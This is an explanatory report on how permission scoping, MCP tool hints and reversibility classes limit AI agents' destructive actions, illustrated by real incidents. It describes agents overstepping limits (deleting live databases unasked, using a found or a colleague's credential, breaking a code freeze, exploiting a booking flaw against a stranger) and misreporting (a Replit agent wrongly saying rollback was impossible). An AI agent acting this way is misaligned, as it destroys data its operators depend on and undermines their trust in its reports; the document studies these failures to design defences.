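# Read, write and delete permissions for AI agents, and how to make destructive actions reversible

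## How AI agents act on data, and why deleting differs from reading

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool is an ordinary software function that looks something up, runs a piece of code, sends a message or changes a record. A model without tools can only produce text, so a person has to carry out the steps it lists (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An agent carries out each step itself with a tool call, which is a request to run a named operation with given arguments, such as `delete_file(path)`.

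Developers increasingly install tools that let AI agents change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 public tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which modify something outside the model. Action tools' share of use, measured by downloads, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads show which tools people installed, but only roughly what their agents then did.

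*Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a chatbot's error as a wrong statement that the user can discard, and an agent's error as a change that outlasts the conversation. In 2025 and 2026, several agents deleted data that nobody had asked them to delete. Two defences against this come from older parts of computing. One is to give a program separate permissions to read, change and delete data. The other is to keep enough information about each change to restore the old state.

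### From a sentence to a changed record

Take a booking company with an agent at its customer service desk. An employee types that Ana Ruiz has a new phone number. The agent reaches the customer database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which software offers tools to AI agents, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Two programs sit between the model and the data. The client runs inside the application that hosts the agent, and the server is a small program in front of the database. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, sets out the messages between them. With a database at the far end, the whole path looks like this:

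1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in plain language and a schema for its arguments.
2. The model receives those descriptions along with the employee's sentence. It first picks a search tool, and the result tells it that Ana Ruiz is customer 4127.
3. The model then outputs the name of a second tool and its arguments. At this point nothing has happened except that a model has produced text.
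4. The client turns that text into a `tools/call` request, which in shortened form might read:

```json
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "update_customer",
              "arguments": { "id": 4127, "phone": "555-0142" } } }
```

5. The server checks the arguments, writes a database command from them and presents its credential. A credential is a token, key or password that tells a system who is calling and what that caller may do.
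6. The database looks up whether this account may update the customer table, and if so it changes the row. The result travels back to the model, which chooses its next step.

Permissions take effect at the sixth step. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an authorised operation on a resource, such as "update" on "the customer table". It calls everything an agent can cause to happen the agent's effective authority. This includes whatever the agent can do through any credential or tool server it can reach, even those nobody meant it to use.

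The database checks whether the account has permission to run the command, without considering what the employee asked for. If the model had picked the wrong Ana Ruiz, or called `delete_customer` instead, the database would still have run the command, provided the account had permission. Accounts often have far more permissions than the task needs. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, using an older type of token that carries broad rights. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues of one repository.

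### Four operations, and what each one loses

Programmers sort operations on stored data into create, read, update and delete. A database has a command for each.

| Operation | Command | State after a mistake | What a repair needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read | SELECT | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Create | INSERT | One row too many | The new row's identifier |
| Update | UPDATE | Old value of a field gone | The old value |
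| Delete | DELETE | Whole row gone | Every value in the row, its identifier, and its links to other records |

Overwriting data, as in the third row of the table, is an easily overlooked way of deleting it. Writing a new phone number over an old one deletes the old one, and saving a file under an existing name destroys the earlier file, even though no command with "delete" in its name has run. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, therefore treats file overwrites and database writes as destructive, like deletions, and has the system save the affected data before each one.

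An operation on a database can be undone from its result alone only if it never turns two different starting states into the same end state. A read passes this test because it leaves the database unchanged. Adding 5 to a stock count also passes, because subtracting 5 restores any starting value. Setting Ana Ruiz's phone number to 555-0142 fails, because two databases that differed only in her old number become identical, and the old number can't be recovered from the result. Deleting her row fails for the same reason, and every field in it is lost.

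An overwrite and a deletion both destroy information, but they differ in how much survives to guide a repair. After a bad update, the row is still there, with its identifier and other fields. If someone such as Ana Ruiz knows the old number, a second update fixes the error. After a bad deletion, staff also lose the record they would have used to find out whom to ask.

A system can make changes reversible, at the expense of some storage, by copying the old value somewhere safe before each one. The operation then produces a pair, the new state and the saved value. Two different starting states can no longer lead to the same pair, so the starting state can be recovered. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an action reversible if the software running the agent holds a recent snapshot of the one object the action changed and can restore that object without outside help.

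Restoring data exactly requires a saved copy, but a copy may not be enough. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the prior state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A sent email fails the third requirement however many backups exist. Reading also carries a risk that an undo command can't reverse, because data that an agent reads can leak.

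In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls involving its models from late 2025 and early 2026 and judged that 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. This estimate is uncertain because Anthropic's own model classified each call separately, with little view of the customer's systems behind it. Of the same calls, 80% came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Irreversible tools make up a much larger share of available tools than irreversible actions seem to make up of calls, and an agent usually has constant access to those tools, though it may rarely call them. Waghmare and Sufi reviewed 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and provisionally labelled 62% as read-only and 21% as irreversible.

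### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

The standard remedy for a program with too much power is least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight design principles, and the first reason given is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, a program should start with no access and gain each permission for a stated reason. If the designer forgets a permission, the program is refused access and somebody soon notices. If the designer instead works from a list of prohibitions and forgets one, the program seems fine until it does something the missing prohibition would have blocked.

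Saltzer and Schroeder separated permission to read from permission to write, using the example of an airline's reservation clerk. The clerk may make and cancel reservations for people whose names the clerk can supply, but may not print the list of everyone who holds one. This seems sensible for a human clerk, who cancels one booking at a time, usually at a customer's request. But if a program that can work through thousands of names used the clerk's account, cancelling would become at least as dangerous as reading.

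Organisations never came close to least privilege, even for people. They assign permissions by role because, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes, nobody could issue a person new permissions for every task. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held. This arrangement survived because people leave most of their extra permissions unused. Fixed scripts are safe for a different reason. A nightly clean-up job may have permission to delete anything in a table, but it runs the same command every night, which a programmer could read beforehand. An agent composes its commands as it goes, yet it often inherits the same kind of broad account. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has equal access to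 all its tools, whether or not the current task calls for them.

The most obvious problem is speed. A person who has misunderstood an instruction has time to start doubting it after deleting a few records, while an agent can delete forty in a single call.

Agents also have to interpret loosely worded tasks. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a second model play the user and supply the tool results from there. In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. The agents still edited files in 6 to 31 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. Some of these edits touched only comments or documentation, which a human checker did not count as real changes, so the rate of consequential edits is lower. *Tenacious AI agents expose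 dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) reported on an Australian who asked an assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it used that flaw to delete a stranger's place on the waitlist.

Agents may also use credentials they come across. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the user's own credential failed while a colleague's valid one lay in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. In some sessions the agent never found the file, so the rate among agents that did must be higher. Similarly, in the PocketOS deletion, the agent found a token that somebody had created for managing web domains but that allowed any operation, according to the Identity Defined Security Alliance.

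Agents often choose a tool with more privilege than the task requires, even among the tools they are authorised to use. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did so in over 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which this tendency grew after a temporary failure.

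*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* points out that an agent's task arrives as text that software can process, so a system could work out new permissions for each task, which was never practical for employees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also makes least privilege its first principle for agents and ties it to the current task. But the permissions then come from the same loosely worded sentence that the agent has to interpret. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing work into tasks can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for broader rights than anyone intended.

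### Forty duplicate customers

The booking company's customer table has 10,000 rows. A second table holds the bookings, each with the ID of the customer who made it. Some people have registered twice, so a manager asks the agent to remove duplicate customers.

The agent reads the table, compares names, email addresses and phone numbers, and picks 40 rows to delete. 37 of them are duplicates. The other 3 belong to separate people with their own bookings, such as a father and son who share a name and email address. The agent deletes all 40 rows with one command and reports that it has removed 40 duplicates.

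By most measures this is good work. The agent's picks were 92.5% correct, and only 3 rows in 10,000 are wrong. The manager has no particular reason to doubt the report, and the error may go unnoticed until one of the three customers calls about a trip.

The effect of deleting a customer who still has bookings depends on a setting that someone chose when they built the database. The database may reject the command, delete the bookings along with the customer, or keep the bookings but blank out the customer's identifier, so that they no longer belong to anyone. The setting also matters for the 37 true duplicates, whose bookings should have been moved to the row that stays. Typing a lost customer's details back in doesn't reconnect them to their old bookings, because the new row has a new identifier.

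Least privilege gives partial protection here. An account limited to this task could not touch the payments table or drop the customer table. But the manager asked for rows to be deleted, so the account needs delete permission, and that permission covers the 3 customers as well as the 37 duplicates. It can't be restricted to true duplicates, because identifying them is the task itself.

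## Cases in which AI agents deleted data

The agent at the booking company deleted slightly more than the manager had asked it to. In the best documented real case, an agent deleted data when nobody had asked it to delete anything.

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs the daily business of car rental firms, including their reservations, payments and customer records. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was stored on a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway.

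### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In Crane's account, the deletion went like this:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that one part of the system presented login details that another part did not accept.
2. The agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume. Nobody had suggested this.
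3. To delete a volume, it needed a Railway token. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. The agent sent one web request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The request named the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
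5. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds.

The permission check at step 4 worked as designed. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API had always run any operation that came with a valid token because customers' automated scripts relied on that. The two companies disagree about why a token for web domains could delete a disk. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's powers, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but the page for creating them did not make the choice clear.

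PocketOS's staff did not intend to let the agent delete volumes, but they let it read files, and one of those files held the token. The agent's read permission therefore brought deleting the live database within what Parkinson and colleagues call its effective authority.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also listed the written rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. This reply is weak evidence of what went on in the model, though much of the press coverage treated it as a confession. A language model asked to explain itself will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds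 that agents can be sycophantic, telling users what those users seem to want to hear. The request to Railway is firmer evidence, since both companies published the same command.

### Which backups survived

PocketOS had backups, but Crane found that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself. Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

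Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data.

In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long PocketOS had waited for an answer. By then the company had already restored the old copy, and its customers were working again with three months of data missing. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, instead describes a 30-hour outage. A program wrote the entry's text, which also files the car rental software under real estate.

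Because of the gap, rental offices had no record of the people who arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months no longer had an account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS was running again "with all their data", and explained that customers can schedule their own backups, while Railway also keeps disaster backups of every customer's data at another site in case a data centre burns down or its hardware fails. The agent's request had set off a cascading delete, which removes a record along with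 the records that depend on it, and this made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. PocketOS had no recent backup it could reach, as Crane said, but Railway had one, which Crane had feared did not exist. That backup was of limited use to PocketOS on Saturday morning because only Railway could see it, and for more than a day Railway's staff could not say whether they could restore the data. Abdelwahab does not explain that delay.

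On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same `volumeDelete` operation. The customer had two volumes attached at the same place, which stopped their database from starting. In *Postgres volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether any copy survived, even a raw snapshot from Railway's own infrastructure. A Railway employee replied that the operation deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window in Railway's documentation covered only deletions made in the dashboard.

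The customer did not mention an AI agent, so this appears to have been a human mistake. Railway therefore had a recent warning that one mistaken request could destroy a live database. The reply did not mention disaster backups, and the thread closed automatically without any report of a recovery. Perhaps Railway's offsite copies did not cover that volume, or perhaps nobody looked for them until a customer's complaint drew a large audience. Neither explanation is confirmed in the published accounts. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

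### Live data within reach of a development job

Futurism compared the PocketOS deletion to an earlier case involving Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025, Lemkin was building an application by giving plain-language instructions to an agent made by the programming company Replit. The agent worked directly on the live data, whereas PocketOS had a separate staging environment. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing, but it ran a database command that emptied a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies.

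The agent had this permission because Replit's product used the same database for development and for the finished application, so any command the agent ran while developing could alter live records. When Lemkin asked whether the data could be recovered, the agent replied that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. A user who had believed the agent would have given up on data that could be recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

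In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering, publicly described an incident set off by a request to delete something. Grigorev was using the agent Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud equipment according to a written description. Terraform lists everything it has created in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform behaved as if nothing existed yet and began to create duplicates of equipment that was already running.

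Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. The agent then found the old state file in an archive that Grigorev had copied over, put it in place and ran `terraform destroy`, a command that removes everything listed in the state file. The old file listed the live DataTalks.Club platform instead of the duplicates, so the command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' coursework, along with its automatic snapshots.

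Grigorev's own AWS credentials allowed all of this because the job required creating and removing infrastructure. The snapshots had disappeared from Grigorev's view, as the backups had at PocketOS. AWS support found a snapshot that customers could not see and restored the database from it about a day later.

### A comparison that emptied the database

In July 2026 an agent emptied a live database with a command whose name suggests that it only compares things, unlike `volumeDelete` and `terraform destroy`, whose names show that they are destructive. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab.

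The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website that compares software tools. They had connected the model Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems in the database's structure and contents on its own. The agent used Prisma, a program that manages the structure of a database. A Prisma project has a folder of migrations, scripts that build all the tables from scratch when Prisma runs them in order.

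The command `prisma migrate diff` shows how two versions of a database's structure differ. To work out what structure a set of migration scripts produces, Prisma runs them on a spare database, called the shadow database. It empties this database first so that existing contents don't affect the result. This is harmless if the shadow database holds nothing of value, but the agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the live database.

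All 22 tables lost their contents, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about tools. Prisma then rebuilt the tables from an outdated migrations folder, which had no scripts for the blog post and API key tables, so those two tables disappeared. The agent reported the damage a few minutes later and began its message by stating that it had destroyed the database.

According to Antipov, the developer could restore most of the data from backups and other places where parts of it survived, but had to rebuild the site and fill the database again. The agent used an account with full rights over the live database. A read-only account would have stopped Prisma at the first table. A filter for words such as "delete" or "drop" in the agent's commands would not have blocked this one.

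### Forty-eight thousand files behind a shortcut

A case from September 2026 also involved a mistake about what an address pointed to, this time in a file system. A developer had asked Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-option prices. The agent finished most of the work but still had to rebuild a testing environment, which normally starts with deleting the old one.

The folder for the old environment contained junctions. A junction is a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place also appear in another, and most programs can't tell it from an ordinary folder unless they check. A safe deletion removes the junction but not the folder it points to. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent's deletion followed the junctions into the developer's live working files. It deleted 48,218 of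 those files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

The developer had saved earlier versions in Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Git keeps this history in a hidden folder inside the project, which is the only copy unless the developer also sends one to another machine. The deletion damaged that folder so badly that the developer could not recover the history. Neither report mentions any recovery of the files.

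It would have been reasonable to let the agent delete the test folder, but it also had permission to delete everything the junctions led to, which rebuilding a test environment did not require. The evidence for this story is thin because both reports trace back to a single Reddit post, which its writer has since deleted. TechRadar took the story from that post, and SC Media UK took it from TechRadar.

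### The television series

In October 2026, several outlets reported that an AI agent had deleted a season of a television programme. The broadcaster that commissioned the programme denies that AI was involved.

Sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an AI agent had deleted the entire finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish competition show, about a month before its scheduled premiere on the channel TV4. The production company, Mastiff, had reportedly given the agent access to the server that held the edit. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised *Aftonbladet*'s report on 14 October and put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" that day but said it did not know of any AI involvement.

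*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion and no AI was involved. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a failed backup for the loss of the edit. The raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the season, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

Both accounts could be true if the human error was giving an agent too much access, but TV4's explicit denial makes that unlikely. Nobody has published what the supposed agent's job was or what it could do on the server. Tom's Hardware guessed in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* that its work included managing files. The claim that an agent was responsible comes from anonymous sources, while TV4 has better access to the facts but also a reputation to protect. The case should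 not count as a deletion by an agent unless further evidence appears. It does show how much harm a failed backup can do, whether a person or an agent deleted the data.

### Where the surviving copies were

How much came back depended less on what the agent had done than on where the other copies were.

| Case | Copies lost or hidden along with the data | What the owner got back, and how |
| --- | --- | --- |
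| PocketOS | Backups attached to the volume | All data, from Railway, after about three days |
| Replit | None; the agent wrongly ruled out a rollback | The database, by a rollback |
| DataTalks.Club | Automatic snapshots | The database, from a snapshot that only AWS could see |
| Claude Opus 5 | None reported | Most data, from backups and other sources |
| 48,000 files | Git history inside the project | Nothing reported |
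| TV series (agent's role denied) | The backup had failed | Raw footage, but not the edit |

At PocketOS, at DataTalks.Club and in the case of the 48,000 files, the owners had some safeguard against mistakes, but the command that destroyed the data also destroyed or hid the safeguard. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered everything because each one's cloud provider held a copy that the agent's credentials could not access. Neither owner had known about the copy beforehand.

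### How far the cases can be trusted as a sample

These cases became public because someone chose to publicise them. Crane ended the PocketOS post by inviting reporters to get in touch, and listed earlier complaints against Cursor to support a case against the company. In one, a user asked for help finding duplicate articles and lost a dissertation. The list shows that other people have had similar trouble, but not how often, because nobody compiles the sessions in which Cursor deleted nothing.

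Deletions are also more likely to be publicised when the data is hard to recover. A founder who loses a company's database in nine seconds is more likely to write about it than a developer who restores a deleted folder within a minute. The published cases therefore probably make agents' deletions look harder to undo than they typically are. They also leave out deletions that nobody notices, such as the booking company's three lost customers. This omission has the opposite effect, because nobody restores data without noticing that it is gone.

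There are certainly more cases than the famous ones. In his blog post *Poll*, Herb Sutter, a well-known expert on the programming language C++, reports hearing regularly from people in different companies and industries whose agents had unexpectedly deleted live data. This is hearsay, but Sutter has many contacts among programmers and no obvious product to sell as a solution.

The largest count is in Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which reports 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The count covers other damage as well as deletions. Cyera's products include software that protects companies' data from AI agents, so the company gains when the number looks alarming.

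Even a perfect count of cases would not give the rate at which they happen, because that also depends on the number of runs in which an agent could have deleted something. 188 cases would be about one in 5,300 if there were a million such runs, but about one in 5.3 million if there were a billion. A company deciding whether to give an agent delete permission would want to know the rate, but nobody has published it. Anthropic's estimate of the share of tool calls that are irreversible is not a substitute, because most of those calls may well have done what the user wanted.

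The cases are better evidence of how data gets lost than of how often it happens. The PocketOS incident is enough to show that an agent will sometimes search for a credential and use it for a purpose its owner never intended, and the DataTalks.Club incident is enough to show that snapshots can disappear along with the database they were meant to protect. An engineer can check a system for both weaknesses without knowing how often agents run into them.

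## Sorting tools by what they change and whether it can be undone

An operator who wants an agent to read freely, change some things and delete almost nothing has to know which tools read, which change and which delete. A tool's name is a poor guide, as `prisma migrate diff` showed. MCP lets server developers label each tool, and in 2026 two research groups proposed finer classes based on whether anyone can undo a tool's effects.

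### The four MCP hints

MCP calls these labels annotations and has had them since March 2025. Four of them describe what a tool does. Each of the four is true or false and has a default that applies if the server's author leaves it out.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do when it is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
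| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The definitions come from the Model Context Protocol's schema, and the client behaviour from a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog. `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only for tools that are not read-only.

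If a tool's author leaves out all four hints, a client should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, since a forgotten label leads to an unnecessary prompt instead of data loss. The defaults work only if clients apply them, and according to the blog post, clients differ in how strictly they do. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) points out that most servers don't use the hints at all. A strict client would have to prompt the user for every call to such a server, including harmless reads, so its developers have a reason to relax the defaults.

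The schema defines "destructive" only by contrast with "additive". By that standard, changing Ana Ruiz's phone number is destructive because it replaces a value instead of adding one. Archiving a customer is harder to classify because it takes the record out of use without losing any data, so two tool authors could reasonably label the same archive tool differently. Sending an email counts as additive because it creates a message and overwrites nothing, even though the email can't be unsent.

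The hints also come from whoever wrote the server, who may be careless or hostile. When MCP's developers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. As a compromise, the developers called every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The MCP specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

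This rule matters most for `readOnlyHint`. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, and a client that relies on the label will skip the prompt that might have stopped the deletion. A false `destructiveHint: true` only causes an unnecessary prompt. A client could therefore accept labels that warn of risk from any server, but accept labels that mark a tool as safe only from servers it trusts. According to the blog post, however, most clients trust any server the user has installed. If a user installs an unknown server, these clients will trust its labels, which the user has probably never seen.

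Even an accurate hint doesn't enforce anything. A tool labeled read-only can still write, because the label doesn't block writes the way a database blocks them from a read-only account. In March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by hint or displayed the hints in its approval prompts. The closest feature in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had switched on.

### Proposals to extend the hints

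A hint describes a tool, but the effect of a call often depends on its arguments. SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, gives the example of a tool called `manage_files` that can read, write or delete. Its author has to declare it destructive, because it sometimes is, and users then get a warning each time the agent reads a file. An SEP is a formal proposal to change MCP. This one would add a request called `tools/resolve`:

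1. Before calling the tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and the arguments it intends to use, such as `"action": "read"`.
2. The server returns the tool's definition with hints that fit those arguments. For a read, `readOnlyHint` would be true and `destructiveHint` false.
3. The client decides whether to prompt the user, and then makes the real call.

The ordinary hints would stay in place and describe the worst case for clients that don't make the request. The proposal would reduce needless prompts, but the server would still describe its own behaviour, so an untrustworthy server could misreport it at this step too. Even a trustworthy server would have to interpret the arguments correctly. In the Prisma case, it would have had to detect that the address given for the shadow database belonged to the live one.

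The March blog post listed five other proposals. People from GitHub and OpenAI wrote one that would label data as well as tools, so that a client could track sensitive material during a session. A group formed in April to consider the proposals together. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* allows the group to recommend changes but not make them. All four proposals on the group's first agenda, including SEP-1862, were still drafts.

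The latest revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, adopted none of them. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to tool annotations, so the same four hints remain, with the same defaults.

None of the four hints records whether anyone can undo a call. Waghmare and Sufi point out that the hints don't specify what action would reverse the call, who has the authority to take it, what it would cost or how long it would remain possible.

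### Four classes and a ratio

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, came to reversibility from a different problem. They wanted users to be able to change their minds while an agent is working. How much this costs depends on what the agent has already done, so they sorted actions by whether the agent can take them back. In their notation, W is the state of the world outside the agent, exec(*a*) is the change that action *a* makes to W, and the sign ∘ joins two changes, with the one on the right happening first. There are four classes:

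- Idempotent (I): the action does not modify W, so there is nothing to undo. Formally, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Reading a file is an example.
- Reversible (R): there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, where id is the change that leaves everything as it was. The examples are creating and deleting a file, and setting and unsetting a flag.
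- Compensable (K): no exact inverse exists, but a further action leaves W in an acceptable state. An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible (X): no compensation exists, or it costs too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The paper uses these definitions to derive the overhead of handling a change of mind. If the new request conflicts with an idempotent action, there is no overhead. If it conflicts with a reversible action, the overhead is one inverse action, which is usually small. Compensation always adds some overhead, however clever the agent is, and after a conflicting irreversible action nobody can fully meet the new request. These results follow from the definitions, so they aren't evidence about real tools, but they do lead to sensible advice. A better model or plan can't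 remove the overhead after the fact, but better tools can. Developers can add a cancel operation, make actions reversible by default or move irreversible steps to the end of a task.

The paper summarises a set of tools with one number, the reversibility ratio of a task T:

ρ(T) = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / (all tools available for T)

Suppose the booking company gives its agent eight tools. Five of them search for customers, open a customer's record, list bookings, look up payments and compare two records, all of which only read data. The sixth archives a customer, which the agent can reverse. The seventh sends an email, and the eighth purges a customer for good. The five reads are idempotent and the archive is reversible, so the ratio is (5 + 1)/8, or 0.75. The email is compensable and the purge is irreversible, so neither counts towards the numerator.

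If the company removes the purge tool, the ratio rises to 6/7, or about 0.86. The agent can still clear up duplicate customer records by archiving them. If it archives the father's record along with the son's, someone can restore the father's.

### Where the scheme breaks down

Zhai and colleagues describe "idempotent" actions as ones that change nothing, but their formula, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), also covers many actions that change a lot. Purging customer 4127 twice has the same effect as purging that customer once, so the purge satisfies the formula. By that test alone, it would count as an action that never needs undoing, and the ratio for the eight tools would be 7/8. The description instead matches the condition exec(*a*) ≡ id, which a read satisfies but a purge does not.

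A developer could easily make this mistake, because MCP uses "idempotent" in the broader sense. The documentation for Nuxt's MCP toolkit has a sample tool that deletes a user account, with `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` both set to true. Those labels are correct, since deleting the same user again has no additional effect. `idempotentHint` means that a client can safely repeat the call after a network failure, but it doesn't mean that the deletion can be undone.

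Reversible actions have a similar problem. Creating a file, deleting a file and setting a flag all lack an exact inverse unless the system records the earlier state. Deleting a new file undoes its creation only if no file of that name existed before. Restoring a deleted file requires a saved copy of its contents. Even setting a flag fails the strict definition, because if the flag was already set, unsetting it leaves it in a state it was not in before.

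The same tool can belong in different classes on different systems. In April 2026, for example, Railway customers could recover a volume deleted in the dashboard but not one deleted through the API, so a list that gave "delete volume" a single class would have been wrong.

The ratio also counts tools rather than calls, but Zhai and colleagues use it to predict calls. They state that a run of *n* actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* that cannot be undone. For the eight tools, a run of 100 calls would include at least 25 emails and purges. This would be true if the agent used every tool equally often, but an agent that made 90 reads and archived 10 customers would send no emails and purge nothing. Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible also suggests that agents use some tools far more than others.

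An operator could also raise the ratio without making the agent any safer. If the booking company kept the purge tool and added 12 more tools for reading, the ratio would rise to 18/20, or 0.90. That is higher than the 0.86 it got by removing the purge tool, but the agent could still destroy any customer's record. A list of the compensable and irreversible tools would be more useful to the company than the ratio.

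Zhai and colleagues tested the ratio on simulated tools they had already sorted into classes. An agent running the model DeepSeek-V3 planned an event, arranged a trip or published a report, and a simulated user changed the request partway through. A separate instance of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5. The paper's own method, which undoes only the work from the first conflicting step onwards, scored an average of 3.70 when every tool was idempotent or reversible, 3.06 at a ratio of 0.75, 2.84 at 0.5 and 2.92 at 0.25. The first few hard-to-undo tools lowered the score most, and adding more made little difference.

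Some of that decline probably has nothing to do with undoing, because the scores of agents that had the final request from the start, and so had nothing to undo, also fell at low ratios, from 3.89 to 3.36. The experiment can't show whether people would sort real tools correctly, because the simulated tools came with the right labels.

### Five classes with conditions attached

Waghmare and Sufi's November 2026 scheme deals with several of these problems. It has five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

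| Class | Name | When it applies | Suggested rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
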